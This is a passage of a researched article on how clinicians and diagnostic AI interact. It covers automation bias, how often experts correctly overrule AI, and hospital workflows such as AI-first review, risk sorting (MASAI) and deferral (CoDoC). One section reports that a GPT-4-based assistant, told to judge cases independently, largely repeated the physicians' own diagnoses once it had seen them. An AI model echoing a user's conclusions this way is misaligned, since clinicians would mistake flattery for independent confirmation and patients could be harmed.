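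Chen's team advises developers to adjust their AI so that it misses fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. The team also warns against adding marks, because reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These recommendations conflict unless the AI itself improves, because the usual way to miss fewer cancers is to mark more places.

All ten people in the study worked as breast-screening readers, so professional experience didn't prevent omission errors. But ten readers are too few to show whether the most experienced did better.

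An older study suggests that computer assistance may hinder the best mammogram readers most. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers examined 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's AI tools. With the software, the 44 less accurate readers' detection rate for the easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher. The six most accurate readers' detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower.

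The software is long out of date, six readers are a small group, and the researchers set the boundaries between the groups after analysing the data. But the result is plausible. The best readers find difficult cancers that software misses, so their accuracy could fall the most if they start to treat unmarked images as normal. The study also measured expertise, which should protect against the software's errors better than years in practice.

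There is good reason to doubt that experience makes clinicians less likely to be swayed by a missing AI alert, though no large comparison of junior and senior clinicians settles the matter. Experienced clinicians probably still miss fewer of these cases than beginners, because they perform better without AI.

### How much of this applies to unusual presentations?

None of these researchers set out to compare junior and senior clinicians on typical and unusual cases. Dratsch and colleagues used mammograms from ordinary practice and varied the AI's answers, while Chen's team included a disproportionate number of the AI's errors in its test. Leroy and colleagues chose some children whose records described few signs of autism, but both of the tool's errors involved children with a medium number of signs.

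A few of the studies come closer to testing unusual cases. Hedman and colleagues planted an error on each of three eardrums, one of which was severely deformed and showed no trace of a bone that doctors normally use as a landmark. Guo and colleagues included 99 cases that were uncertain during the operation, when surgeons needed an answer, and 160 tumours that had spread to the lung from elsewhere. Cusacovich and colleagues chose 40 difficult cases, and the AI helped most with the hardest of them. But a difficult case isn't necessarily unusual, and their measure of difficulty has the same weakness as their measure of ability, because it came from how the unaided physicians had done.

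For a rough estimate using the catch-rate formula, suppose that clinicians keep half of their right answers after seeing a wrong suggestion and correct a tenth of their wrong ones, roughly as in the eardrum experiment. A children's radiologist who would correctly read 80% of the X-rays that an AI trained on adults gets wrong would catch 42% of its errors (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1). A physician who would recognise only 20% of the rare diseases that an AI misses would catch 18% (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1).

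Greater resistance to the AI would help the radiologist far more than the physician. If both kept 90% of their right answers, the radiologist's catch rate would rise to 74% and the physician's only to 26%. With rare diseases, the physician's main obstacle is not knowing the answer, so resisting the AI more would help little.

How often clinicians keep a correct answer when the AI disagrees may also depend on the kind of error. A radiologist would probably reject an AI's count of two kidneys when the scan plainly shows one. A wrong diagnosis of gastritis is more plausible in a 79-year-old woman with nausea and a normal ECG, and a physician who had suspected a heart problem could easily drop that suspicion.

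## How often is an experienced clinician right to overrule the AI?

Knowing how often clinicians catch the AI's errors means little without knowing how often they wrongly overrule it. Suppose an AI decides whether each of 100 scans shows cancer and gets 95 of them right. A radiologist who always gave the opposite answer would catch all five errors but get the other 95 scans wrong. Nobody works like that, but a radiologist who overrules the AI too readily can also catch many of its errors and still do more harm than good.

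### Rejecting the AI's reading of an eardrum

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, counted both kinds of override. Three professors of otology (the study of the ear) and ten residents in specialist training each classified 100 eardrum images as showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. They did this unaided and then, three months later, with the AI's answers shown. The AI was right on 95 of the images.

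The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33 (31.7%). Professors rejected the AI's answer in 34% of their disagreements with it, senior residents in 16%, and junior residents in 20%. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents in 8 of 48.

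The AI still helped a great deal. Across all the assessments, the doctors corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The professors' accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7%, but they would have reached 95% by accepting all the AI's answers.

Even so, the professors showed some judgement about when to reject the AI's answer. The AI was wrong on only five images, so it was wrong in at most 15 of their 76 disagreements with it, or about 20%. When the professors rejected its answer, they were right 42% of the time.

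According to the published counts, the professors gave the right diagnosis in 11 of the 15 assessments where the AI was wrong, or 73%. That is well above the 45.5% that Dratsch and colleagues found among their most experienced mammogram readers. But the professors also gave a wrong diagnosis in 27 of the 285 assessments where the AI was right, so they made 16 fewer right diagnoses than the AI alone.

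In about half of those 27 mistakes, the professor had diagnosed the same image correctly three months earlier, then gave a wrong answer with the right one on the screen. Distrust of the AI probably did not cause these mistakes. Yi and colleagues attribute such reversals to ordinary variation in how a person judges the same image twice. Haste may have contributed, since the doctors had a minute for each image and typically took three seconds.

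Yi and colleagues also suggest that the AI may have led the professors to see fluid where there was none. This can't explain much, because a professor dropped a different first diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only twice. However, all the figures for the professors are uncertain, because they come from three people and five AI errors.

### Barrett's oesophagus

In Barrett's oesophagus, acid reflux has changed the lining of the gullet in a way that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, to look for cancer or precancerous growths in videos of the condition, with and without AI.

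In 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%), the endoscopist disregarded correct AI advice and settled on a wrong diagnosis. In 154 of those 165, the endoscopist had started with the wrong diagnosis and kept it. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, experts kept their own answer 72% of the time and non-experts 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

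In the remaining 11 decisions, the endoscopist changed a right answer that the AI supported to a wrong one. Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely to do this and suggest algorithm aversion as the reason. But the finding is based on only five changes by experts and six by non-experts, and some of these may be the same ordinary variation as in the eardrum study. The two groups also had fairly similar experience. The experts had practised for 15 years on average and saw 71 Barrett's cases a year, compared with 10 years and 60 cases for the non-experts.

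Roser and colleagues estimate that "blind trust" in the AI would have made about 16% more diagnoses correct. But the endoscopists correctly overruled the AI 55 times, and the estimate doesn't subtract those diagnoses, which blind trust would have lost. The net gain would still have been large, at 110 diagnoses, raising accuracy from 74% to 85%.

The next table gives both rates for each group, calculated from the published counts. The last column is the break-even error rate, *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*).

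| | AI errors caught (*c*) | Right AI answers overruled (*w*) | Checking helps if the AI is wrong on more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 73% | 9% | 11% of cases |
| Senior residents | 56–68% | 4–5% | 7% |
| Junior residents | 32–40% | 11% | 21–25% |
| Barrett's experts | 33% | 19% | 37% |
| Barrett's non-experts | 37% | 19% | 34% |

The AI was wrong on 5% of the eardrum images and 15% of the Barrett's decisions, so none of the five groups did better than the AI alone.

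### Physicians with language models

The best-known result on language models comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of the now outdated GPT-4 in late 2023. Fifty US physicians received up to six written cases each, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

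We can't tell from the trial how often the physicians rejected good advice. The researchers gave GPT-4 each case with a carefully developed prompt, whereas the physicians typed their own questions, so they may never have seen an answer as good as the one that scored 92%. Sánchez points out that nobody tested the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting and dismissing correct suggestions. The physicians had also been in practice for a median of only three years.

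A later trial had a better result. It tested 92 physicians on five cases about managing patients rather than diagnosing them, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

Like physicians, people in other fields tend to fall short of a stronger AI even when they work with it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how much scores normally vary), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The result depended most on which of the two was better alone. When it was the AI, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, but when it was the person,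 the combination did better than either by 0.46.

In two of the tasks in that analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

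Newer reviews do not overturn this. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a pooled analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis limited to language models, which found possible but very uncertain benefits that depended on the task.

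### Should experienced clinicians defer more?

One reading of this evidence is that clinicians, including experienced ones, should defer more often to a more accurate AI. A Perspective in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 took this furthest, arguing that AI alone is likely to be better at medicine's cognitive work than physicians, even physicians who use AI. It also claims that having humans correct AI errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Physicians Practice, 2026). Khosla Ventures, a firm that invests in AI companies, carries the Perspective on its website. The Perspective is partly a reply to Robert Wachter, who argues in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from physicians aided by AI.

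*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues that helps explain why clinicians gain less from AI than they could. AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and correcting this mistake would mean deferring more. They also ignored the overlap between their information and the AI's, so they treated its prediction as more independent of their own judgement than it was.

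Alternatively, these tests may understate the value of overruling the AI because they contain few of the cases on which it fails. Yi and colleagues removed every image that two otologists had labelled differently, and did not record how many they removed. Goh and colleagues excluded "exceedingly rare" cases, and Roser and colleagues left out videos with poor visibility. An AI can do much worse on harder material, as in the simulated consultations run by Cusacovich and colleagues, where it was wrong more than a third of the time.

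The eardrum study also had no independent check on who was right. It used the two otologists' labels both to train the AI and to score the test. If a professor noticed something both otologists had missed, the professor would have been marked wrong, and the AI would have been marked right if it had learned to miss the same thing.

How often a clinician is right to overrule the AI depends heavily on the AI's error rate. The AI was wrong on 5% of the images, and the otology professors were right in about 29% of the cases where they overruled it. If it had been wrong on 30%, and the professors had corrected its wrong answers and rejected its right ones at the same rates, they would have been right about 77% of the time when they overruled it. Accuracy would then have been about 85% with their check and 70% without it.

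That calculation doesn't favor every group of experts. If the AI were wrong 30% of the time and experts had the same rates as the Barrett's experts, only about 43% of overrides would be right, and checking would still do more harm than good. Both rates would probably be worse for conditions an endoscopist rarely sees.

The two interpretations probably hold for different patients. A children's radiologist reading an X-ray unlike the AI's training data is like the people identifying birds, and should overrule the AI fairly freely. A physician facing a rare disease he or she has never seen is more like the people judging hotel reviews. If the AI names a disease that fits, the physician's unfamiliarity with it is a poor reason to reject the suggestion.

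These experiments also forced the clinicians to choose an answer, which a physician on duty can often put off. The physician who doubts that the 79-year-old woman has gastritis can order a troponin test before deciding whether the AI is wrong, since the test costs little and will help settle the question. In a case like hers, doubting the AI is worthwhile even if the doubt is usually mistaken.

### What evidence would settle it?

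Hospitals already record many overrides. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

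The rejection rate may have fallen to 12% because the radiologists had learned when the AI was reliable, because they had stopped checking properly, or because they worried about liability for overruling it. The rate alone doesn't show which. Follow-up scans provide a little more evidence. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. Some of those overrides were probably false alarms, but treatment may have dissolved other clots in the meantime, and patients who have a second scan are not a random sample.

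To decide between the two readings, a study would need to record the clinician's diagnosis before the AI's answer appears, then the AI's answer, then the final decision. It would need to establish the true diagnosis from later tests or the course of the illness, independently of the AI and the participating clinicians. People who had not seen the AI's answers would also have to sort the cases into typical and unusual.

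The study would have to be large. If 10% of patients have an unusual presentation and the AI is wrong about 20% of those, 1,000 patients would include only 20 such errors. A clinician who caught ten of them could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 70%. With 5,000 patients there would be 100 such errors, and catching half would narrow the range to about 40% to 60%. Comparing junior with senior clinicians would take even more patients.

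*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a statistical test of whether clinicians have information that an algorithm lacks, and applies it to emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. An algorithm must give the same score to two patients whose recorded data are identical, so physicians who can still tell which of the two is in more danger must be using other information. The paper argues for keeping experts involved even where an algorithm easily outperforms them. But physicians who pass the test could still lower accuracy by overruling the algorithm at the wrong times.

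If the AI alone did better than experienced clinicians using AI, even on unusual cases, the argument for deferring to it would be strong. If the clinicians did better on unusual cases, the argument for overruling the AI would depend on whether they could recognise those cases at the time.

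## How should diagnostic work be divided between clinician and AI?

A hospital can decide when physicians see the AI's answer and which patients the AI handles with little or no help from a clinician, even though it can't control whether a physician overrules the AI in a particular case. A workflow that improves the average result can still make things worse for patients with unusual presentations, such as a 79-year-old woman whose heart attack looks like gastritis.

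### AI shown during reading

In many hospitals, the clinician opens a scan or starts a consultation, the AI adds marks or suggestions, and the clinician considers these alongside the scan or consultation before deciding.

This works well on average for finding abnormalities in images. Sánchez describes a 685-patient trial of software that marks possible growths on live colonoscopy video. The software raised the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that a Korean study of mammograms read by a single radiologist found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it.

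The weakness is that the clinician never looks at the case without the AI's influence. If the AI misses an unusual cancer, the lack of a flag may reassure the person reading the scan, as the eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers suggests. In a consultation, "gastritis" might appear on the screen as soon as the physician types in the woman's nausea, and the physician might then never ask about the stairs. The hospital also has no record of what the physician would have concluded alone, so it can't tell afterwards whether the AI contributed to a mistake.

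### Clinician first or AI first

In a clinician-first workflow, the clinician assesses the patient, records a diagnosis, reads the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes the diagnosis. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician reads the AI's answer before forming a diagnosis.

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a clinician.

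The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case, read the AI's five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI gave its own analysis, noted where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and commented on each diagnosis. The physician could then revise their answers.

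| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The cases and scoring were the same as in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, where access to ordinary GPT-4 had made little difference. The 75% comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI's output.

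Both orders clearly beat conventional resources, but the 3-point gap between them could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 points. AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that would most affect a patient. Years of experience made no significant difference to the overall scores.

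Consulting the AI second also did some harm. After the physician saw the AI's answer, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, or about 8% of cases.

### When the AI repeats the clinician

An AI that answers second should offer an independent opinion, and the researchers had told this one to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. After reading the transcripts, they suspected that it wasn't doing so, and they checked 58 cases, 29 from each group. They looked in the AI's lists from both groups for the diagnoses that physicians in the AI-second group had written before seeing the AI's answers. The trial's 2025 preprint explains this comparison more fully.

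The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 sampled cases (48%) when it had seen the physician's answers, but in only one (3%) when it answered the same written cases first. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and the sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

So a physician who enters "gastritis, gallstones, stomach virus" for the 79-year-old woman may get all three back from the AI and take this as independent confirmation, which would make the error look better supported.

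Hospitals can avoid most of this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's diagnosis, and by hiding the AI's result until the physician has recorded a diagnosis. The case description would still depend on what the physician chose to ask and write down.

An AI can sometimes do better by taking account of what clinicians think. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes research on complex cases in which the pooled suggestions of several clinicians improved the AI's ranking of diagnoses. But an AI that has taken clinicians' opinions into account is less useful for checking those opinions, even if its answers are more accurate.

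### The best average score and independent judgment

Everett and colleagues suspect that clinicians find an AI's answer more persuasive when they see it first. If so, showing the AI's answer first should work well whenever the AI is more accurate than the clinician, as it was on the study's six cases. The researchers acknowledge that results could differ on atypical cases.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how that could happen. It includes only patients for whom either the AI's diagnosis or the clinician's own is right, but not both. It assumes that clinicians adopt the AI's answer for 80% of these patients when they see it before making their own diagnosis, and for 60% when they see it afterward.

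| | Per 100 typical patients | Per 100 unusual patients |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the clinician is right | 5 | 20 |
| Change in correct diagnoses, AI first | +12 | −8 |
| Change in correct diagnoses, clinician first | +9 | −6 |

If 900 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have typical presentations, the AI-first workflow adds 100 correct diagnoses overall and the clinician-first workflow adds 75. A trial on a representative sample would therefore favour the AI-first workflow. But patients with unusual presentations do worse under both workflows than with no AI, and worst under the AI-first workflow.

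Showing clinicians the AI's suggestions first also makes it hard to study whether their experience protects against its errors. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary-care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top-ranked one in 60.9%, but those figures don't show whether they agreed with the AI usually because it was right or usually because they followed its suggestions.

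For unusual presentations, recording the clinician's diagnosis first seems better. This approach may lose a few points on the average case, though the trial was inconclusive on this. It also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could also be due to chance. The advantage is that a physician who has written "possible heart attack" must deliberately cross it out to follow the AI. Sánchez also favours forming hypotheses before consulting the AI, but as part of a conceptual framework, and notes that no study has demonstrated an effect on patients.

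### Separate diagnoses, with disagreements sent to a second clinician

The clinician and the AI can also each make a diagnosis without seeing the other's, and software then compares the two. The diagnosis stands if they match. Otherwise, the case goes to a second clinician who was not involved in the first diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues recommend this because always deferring to either the clinician or the AI would erode the independence that makes two opinions worthwhile.

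Breast screening already works in much the same way without AI. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that a consensus conference or arbitration may follow. Researchers added AI to that arrangement in a study called ScreenTrustCAD. Radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and any mammogram with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone. One radiologist plus the AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists.

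This workflow helps in an unusual case when only the clinician or only the AI is wrong. A second clinician reviews the woman's case if the physician suspects a heart attack and the AI lists gastritis first, but not if both settle on gastritis. Amoei and colleagues therefore warn against treating agreement as a goal, since the clinician and the AI may agree on a wrong diagnosis.

In the earlier hypothetical group of 900 typical and 100 unusual patients, with the same error rates, either the clinician or the AI, but not both, would be wrong about 69 typical patients and 46 unusual ones. These disagreements would send about 115 patients to the second clinician. Of those, 40% would have unusual presentations, compared with 10% of the whole group, and nobody would have had to recognise them as unusual.

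How much the separate workflow helps depends on the second clinician. The AI alone misdiagnoses 30 of the 100 unusual patients. The workflow leaves the 12 errors that the AI and the first clinician both make, plus any the second clinician makes on the 46 cases where they disagree. If the second clinician is right about 60% of the disagreements, about 30 errors remain, no better than the AI alone. If the second clinician is right about 80% of them, about 21 remain. A hospital would gain little by sending the disagreements to whichever colleague is free, and more by sending them to someone who knows the disease.

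Some hospitals might prefer to settle disagreements with a formula, which takes no extra staff. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* tested this on fetal scans for a missing corpus callosum, the nerve fibres that connect the brain's two halves. Clinicians gave a diagnosis and a confidence score, and the formula combined these with the AI's probability. The AI counted for 70% of the result for junior clinicians and 50% for senior ones. For senior clinicians, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.1%.

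However, a formula like this favours whichever side is more confident. If a senior clinician is 90% sure that the structure is missing and the AI puts the probability at 5%, the average is 47.5%. With a cut-off of 50%, the scan counts as normal. An AI that is confidently wrong about an unusual scan can therefore override an experienced clinician who is right, and no second clinician reviews the scan.

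### AI that sorts cases by risk

In a sorting workflow, the AI scores every case before a clinician sees it. The score determines how soon clinicians review the case, or how many of them do. The best evidence comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

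Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported workflow ran:

1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but turned on the AI's marks only after reading the images themselves.
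4. For mammograms in the top 1% of risk, they had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

If the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram went through the standard double reading.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
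| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are not detected at screening but are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. This is good evidence that interval cancers did not rise by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set, but it doesn't establish that they fell. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't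 measure deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is much stronger evidence than any experiment with written cases, because it involved real patients and followed them up. It tested the risk score, the marks and the reading rule together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year, so a programme that left single reading to beginners might get a different result.

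### What MASAI shows about rare cancers

When the AI fails to recognise a cancer in this workflow, it gives the mammogram a low score, so one radiologist reads it instead of two. That radiologist also sees the score. Hernström and colleagues showed it hoping that radiologists would be less inclined to call back women at low risk and more alert when the risk was high. This is sensible for most women, but it makes the radiologist less suspicious of the cancers that the AI has missed. At least one radiologist still looks at every mammogram, unlike in the workflow that Bernstein and colleagues simulated, where the AI removed low-risk mammograms altogether.

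*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* suggests roughly how many cancers this could affect. Version 1.7, used in MASAI, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55%. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers, so the improvement did not extend to cancers that radiologists had not found at screening. Some of those may have been invisible or not yet present, in which case a second reader wouldn't have helped.

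The trial had too few cases of rare cancers to answer the question for them. AI-supported screening found eight mucinous (mucus-producing) cancers, and standard screening found four. The trial included one angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels. The analysis left out five women diagnosed with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that can also show up on a mammogram.

Invasive lobular cancer, a more common type, can look subtle on a mammogram. AI-supported screening found more cancers overall than standard screening but fewer lobular cancers (31 versus 40). The difference in lobular cases could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI tends to give lobular cancers low scores, but mentioned an earlier study that doesn't support this.

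Even a very large trial could easily miss a drop in the detection of rare cancers. If a type affects one in 10,000 women screened, each half of MASAI would include about five cases. By a rough calculation, a trial would need close to a million women for an 80% chance of showing that the AI workflow detected only half as many of these cancers as standard screening. MASAI also used one AI system and one manufacturer's mammography machines, so it doesn't show how the workflow performs on images unlike those the AI was developed for.

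### AI that defers selected cases

Under a deferral rule, the AI hands some cases to a clinician instead of answering. The AI scores each case, and software checks whether the score falls in a range where the AI tends to do worse than clinicians. If it does, a clinician makes the diagnosis. Otherwise the AI's answer stands and no clinician reads the case.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, developed an algorithm called CoDoC to find those ranges. It learns from past cases with a known outcome, for which the hospital has both the AI's score and the clinicians' diagnosis. For each level of score, it estimates who was right more often. An invented hospital with 1,000 past cases might get this result:

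| AI's score for disease | Past cases | AI right | Clinicians right | Who answers in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 600 | 98% | 96% | AI |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 250 | 76% | 88% | Clinician |
| Above 0.8 | 150 | 96% | 93% | AI |

On mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. These results come from an analysis of existing data that did not affect any patient's care, and Google DeepMind (2023), part of the company behind CoDoC, describes the setting as hypothetical.

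The rule fails when the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose ten of the 600 patients with the lowest scores have the disease in an unusual form, and the AI is right about two of them while clinicians are right about six. If the AI is right about 586 of the other 590, its accuracy in that range is still 98%, so under the rule the AI still answers. CoDoC uses the score, not the image, so it treats these ten patients like everyone else with a low score. This is another case of hidden stratification, but here no clinician reviews these patients and could notice the mistake.

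More past cases would not solve this, because the ten patients have the same scores as hundreds of healthy people. Making the AI defer more often would eventually send the ten to clinicians, but clinicians would then have most of the work back. In an older experiment, *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, an algorithm predicted from medical records whether patients had other illnesses. To raise its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.70 to 0.82, it had to defer 54% of patients. Accounting for the algorithm's uncertainty reduced that to 49%.

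Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, has proposed a stricter division. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI would read the cases it is confident about and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. This would protect clinicians from unhelpful suggestions, since his team found that uncertain AI advice harmed radiologists' performance. But the division relies on both the AI's and the clinician's confidence, and neither falls as much as it should in unusual cases.

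### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Hospitals can add a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which compares each new case with the AI's training data. In a common design, the AI converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the detector measures the distance between the new image's list and those of the training images. If the distance is above a set threshold, a clinician reads the case, however confident the AI is.

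Such a detector would be well suited to flagging the child's X-ray shown to an AI trained on adults, or an image from unfamiliar equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes an AI that classified thyroid cells on 100 slides. Its AUC was 0.978 on images from a slide scanner and 0.895 on smartphone photographs of the same slides. A detector might have sent the photographs to a pathologist, but the developers instead raised the AUC on smartphone photographs to 0.960 by varying the colours of the training images.

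Every detector also flags some typical cases. If one flags 60 of the 100 unusual patients in the invented group and 5% of the 900 typical ones, clinicians receive 105 cases, including 45 false flags. Reviewing the false flags takes clinicians' time but hardly changes the number of errors, which stays at about 54, the same as when clinicians checked only the 60 unusual cases. A lower threshold would find more of the 40 unusual patients that the detector missed, but it would also produce more false flags.

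Detectors are much less useful when a common disease has atypical signs. Nothing in the 79-year-old woman's record is unfamiliar, since thousands of patients with stomach trouble have similar records.

For patients like her, a written rule may work better. Amoei and colleagues suggest that rare, atypical or urgent presentations should trigger closer review, instead of checking a fixed share of all cases. An emergency department could require physicians to record their own diagnosis and consider a troponin test for every older patient with diabetes and unexplained nausea or exhaustion, regardless of which diagnoses the AI lists. Such a rule would help only with atypical presentations that doctors already know about.

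### Comparing the workflows

No trial has compared all these workflows on unusual presentations, so the choice between them depends partly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. Sorting is the best-supported workflow for screening large numbers of mostly healthy people, provided a radiologist still reads every image. For a sick patient in an emergency department, where a plausible wrong answer can end the search for the right one, the physician should diagnose first, and the AI should work from the case without seeing the physician's conclusion. Sending disagreements to a specialist would be safer still, if one is available.

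| Workflow | Does the hospital have the clinician's own answer? | What happens if the AI is wrong about an unusual case | Evidence on average results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown during reading | No | The clinician may overlook what the AI leaves out | More adenomas and breast cancers found |
| Clinician first, AI second | Yes | The clinician may drop a right answer, or the AI may repeat the clinician's wrong one | 82%, against 75% without AI (Everett and colleagues) |
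| AI first, clinician second | No | The clinician starts from the wrong answer | 85%, against 75% without AI (Everett and colleagues) |
| Separate diagnoses, disagreements to a second clinician | Yes | A second clinician reviews the case, unless the first made the same mistake | Good results in breast screening with AI as an extra reader |
| AI sorts cases by risk | Only if the clinician reads before seeing the AI's output | Fewer clinicians look at the case, or they look later | More cancers found with 44% less reading (MASAI) |
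| AI defers selected cases | Only for deferred cases | No clinician sees the case if the AI is confident | 25% fewer false alarms on past mammograms (CoDoC) |
| Deferral plus a detector of unfamiliar inputs | Only for deferred or flagged cases | A clinician sees the case if the input looks unfamiliar, but not if it looks ordinary | Works on obviously different images, less reliably on subtle differences |

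## Do explanations, confidence scores and training help clinicians spot a wrong answer?

In any workflow, a physician who sees "gastritis" at the top of an AI's list has to judge whether to believe it. Developers try to help by adding an explanation or a confidence score to the AI's answer, and hospitals by training their staff.

Explanations usually make clinicians trust an AI more, but there is much less evidence that they make its errors easier to spot. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that measured trust, and explanations raised it in 24. Only six studies measured safety. Explanations improved it in two, worsened it in two, and had a mixed effect or none in the other two.

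### How a heatmap works

A heatmap colours the regions of an image that most influenced a model's answer. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Models for Estimating Breslow Thickness from Dermoscopic Images*, a review of AI for melanoma, explains that a heatmap can show whether a model is using medically meaningful features or irrelevant artefacts. For example, if a model reports a collapsed lung and the heatmap highlights the chest drain, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the answer.

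A widely used method called Grad-CAM builds the heatmap from the model's intermediate results. Partway through its calculation, an image model holds a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where the model has detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM then works in three steps:

1. It calculates how much the score for the chosen answer would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly. The average becomes that grid's weight.
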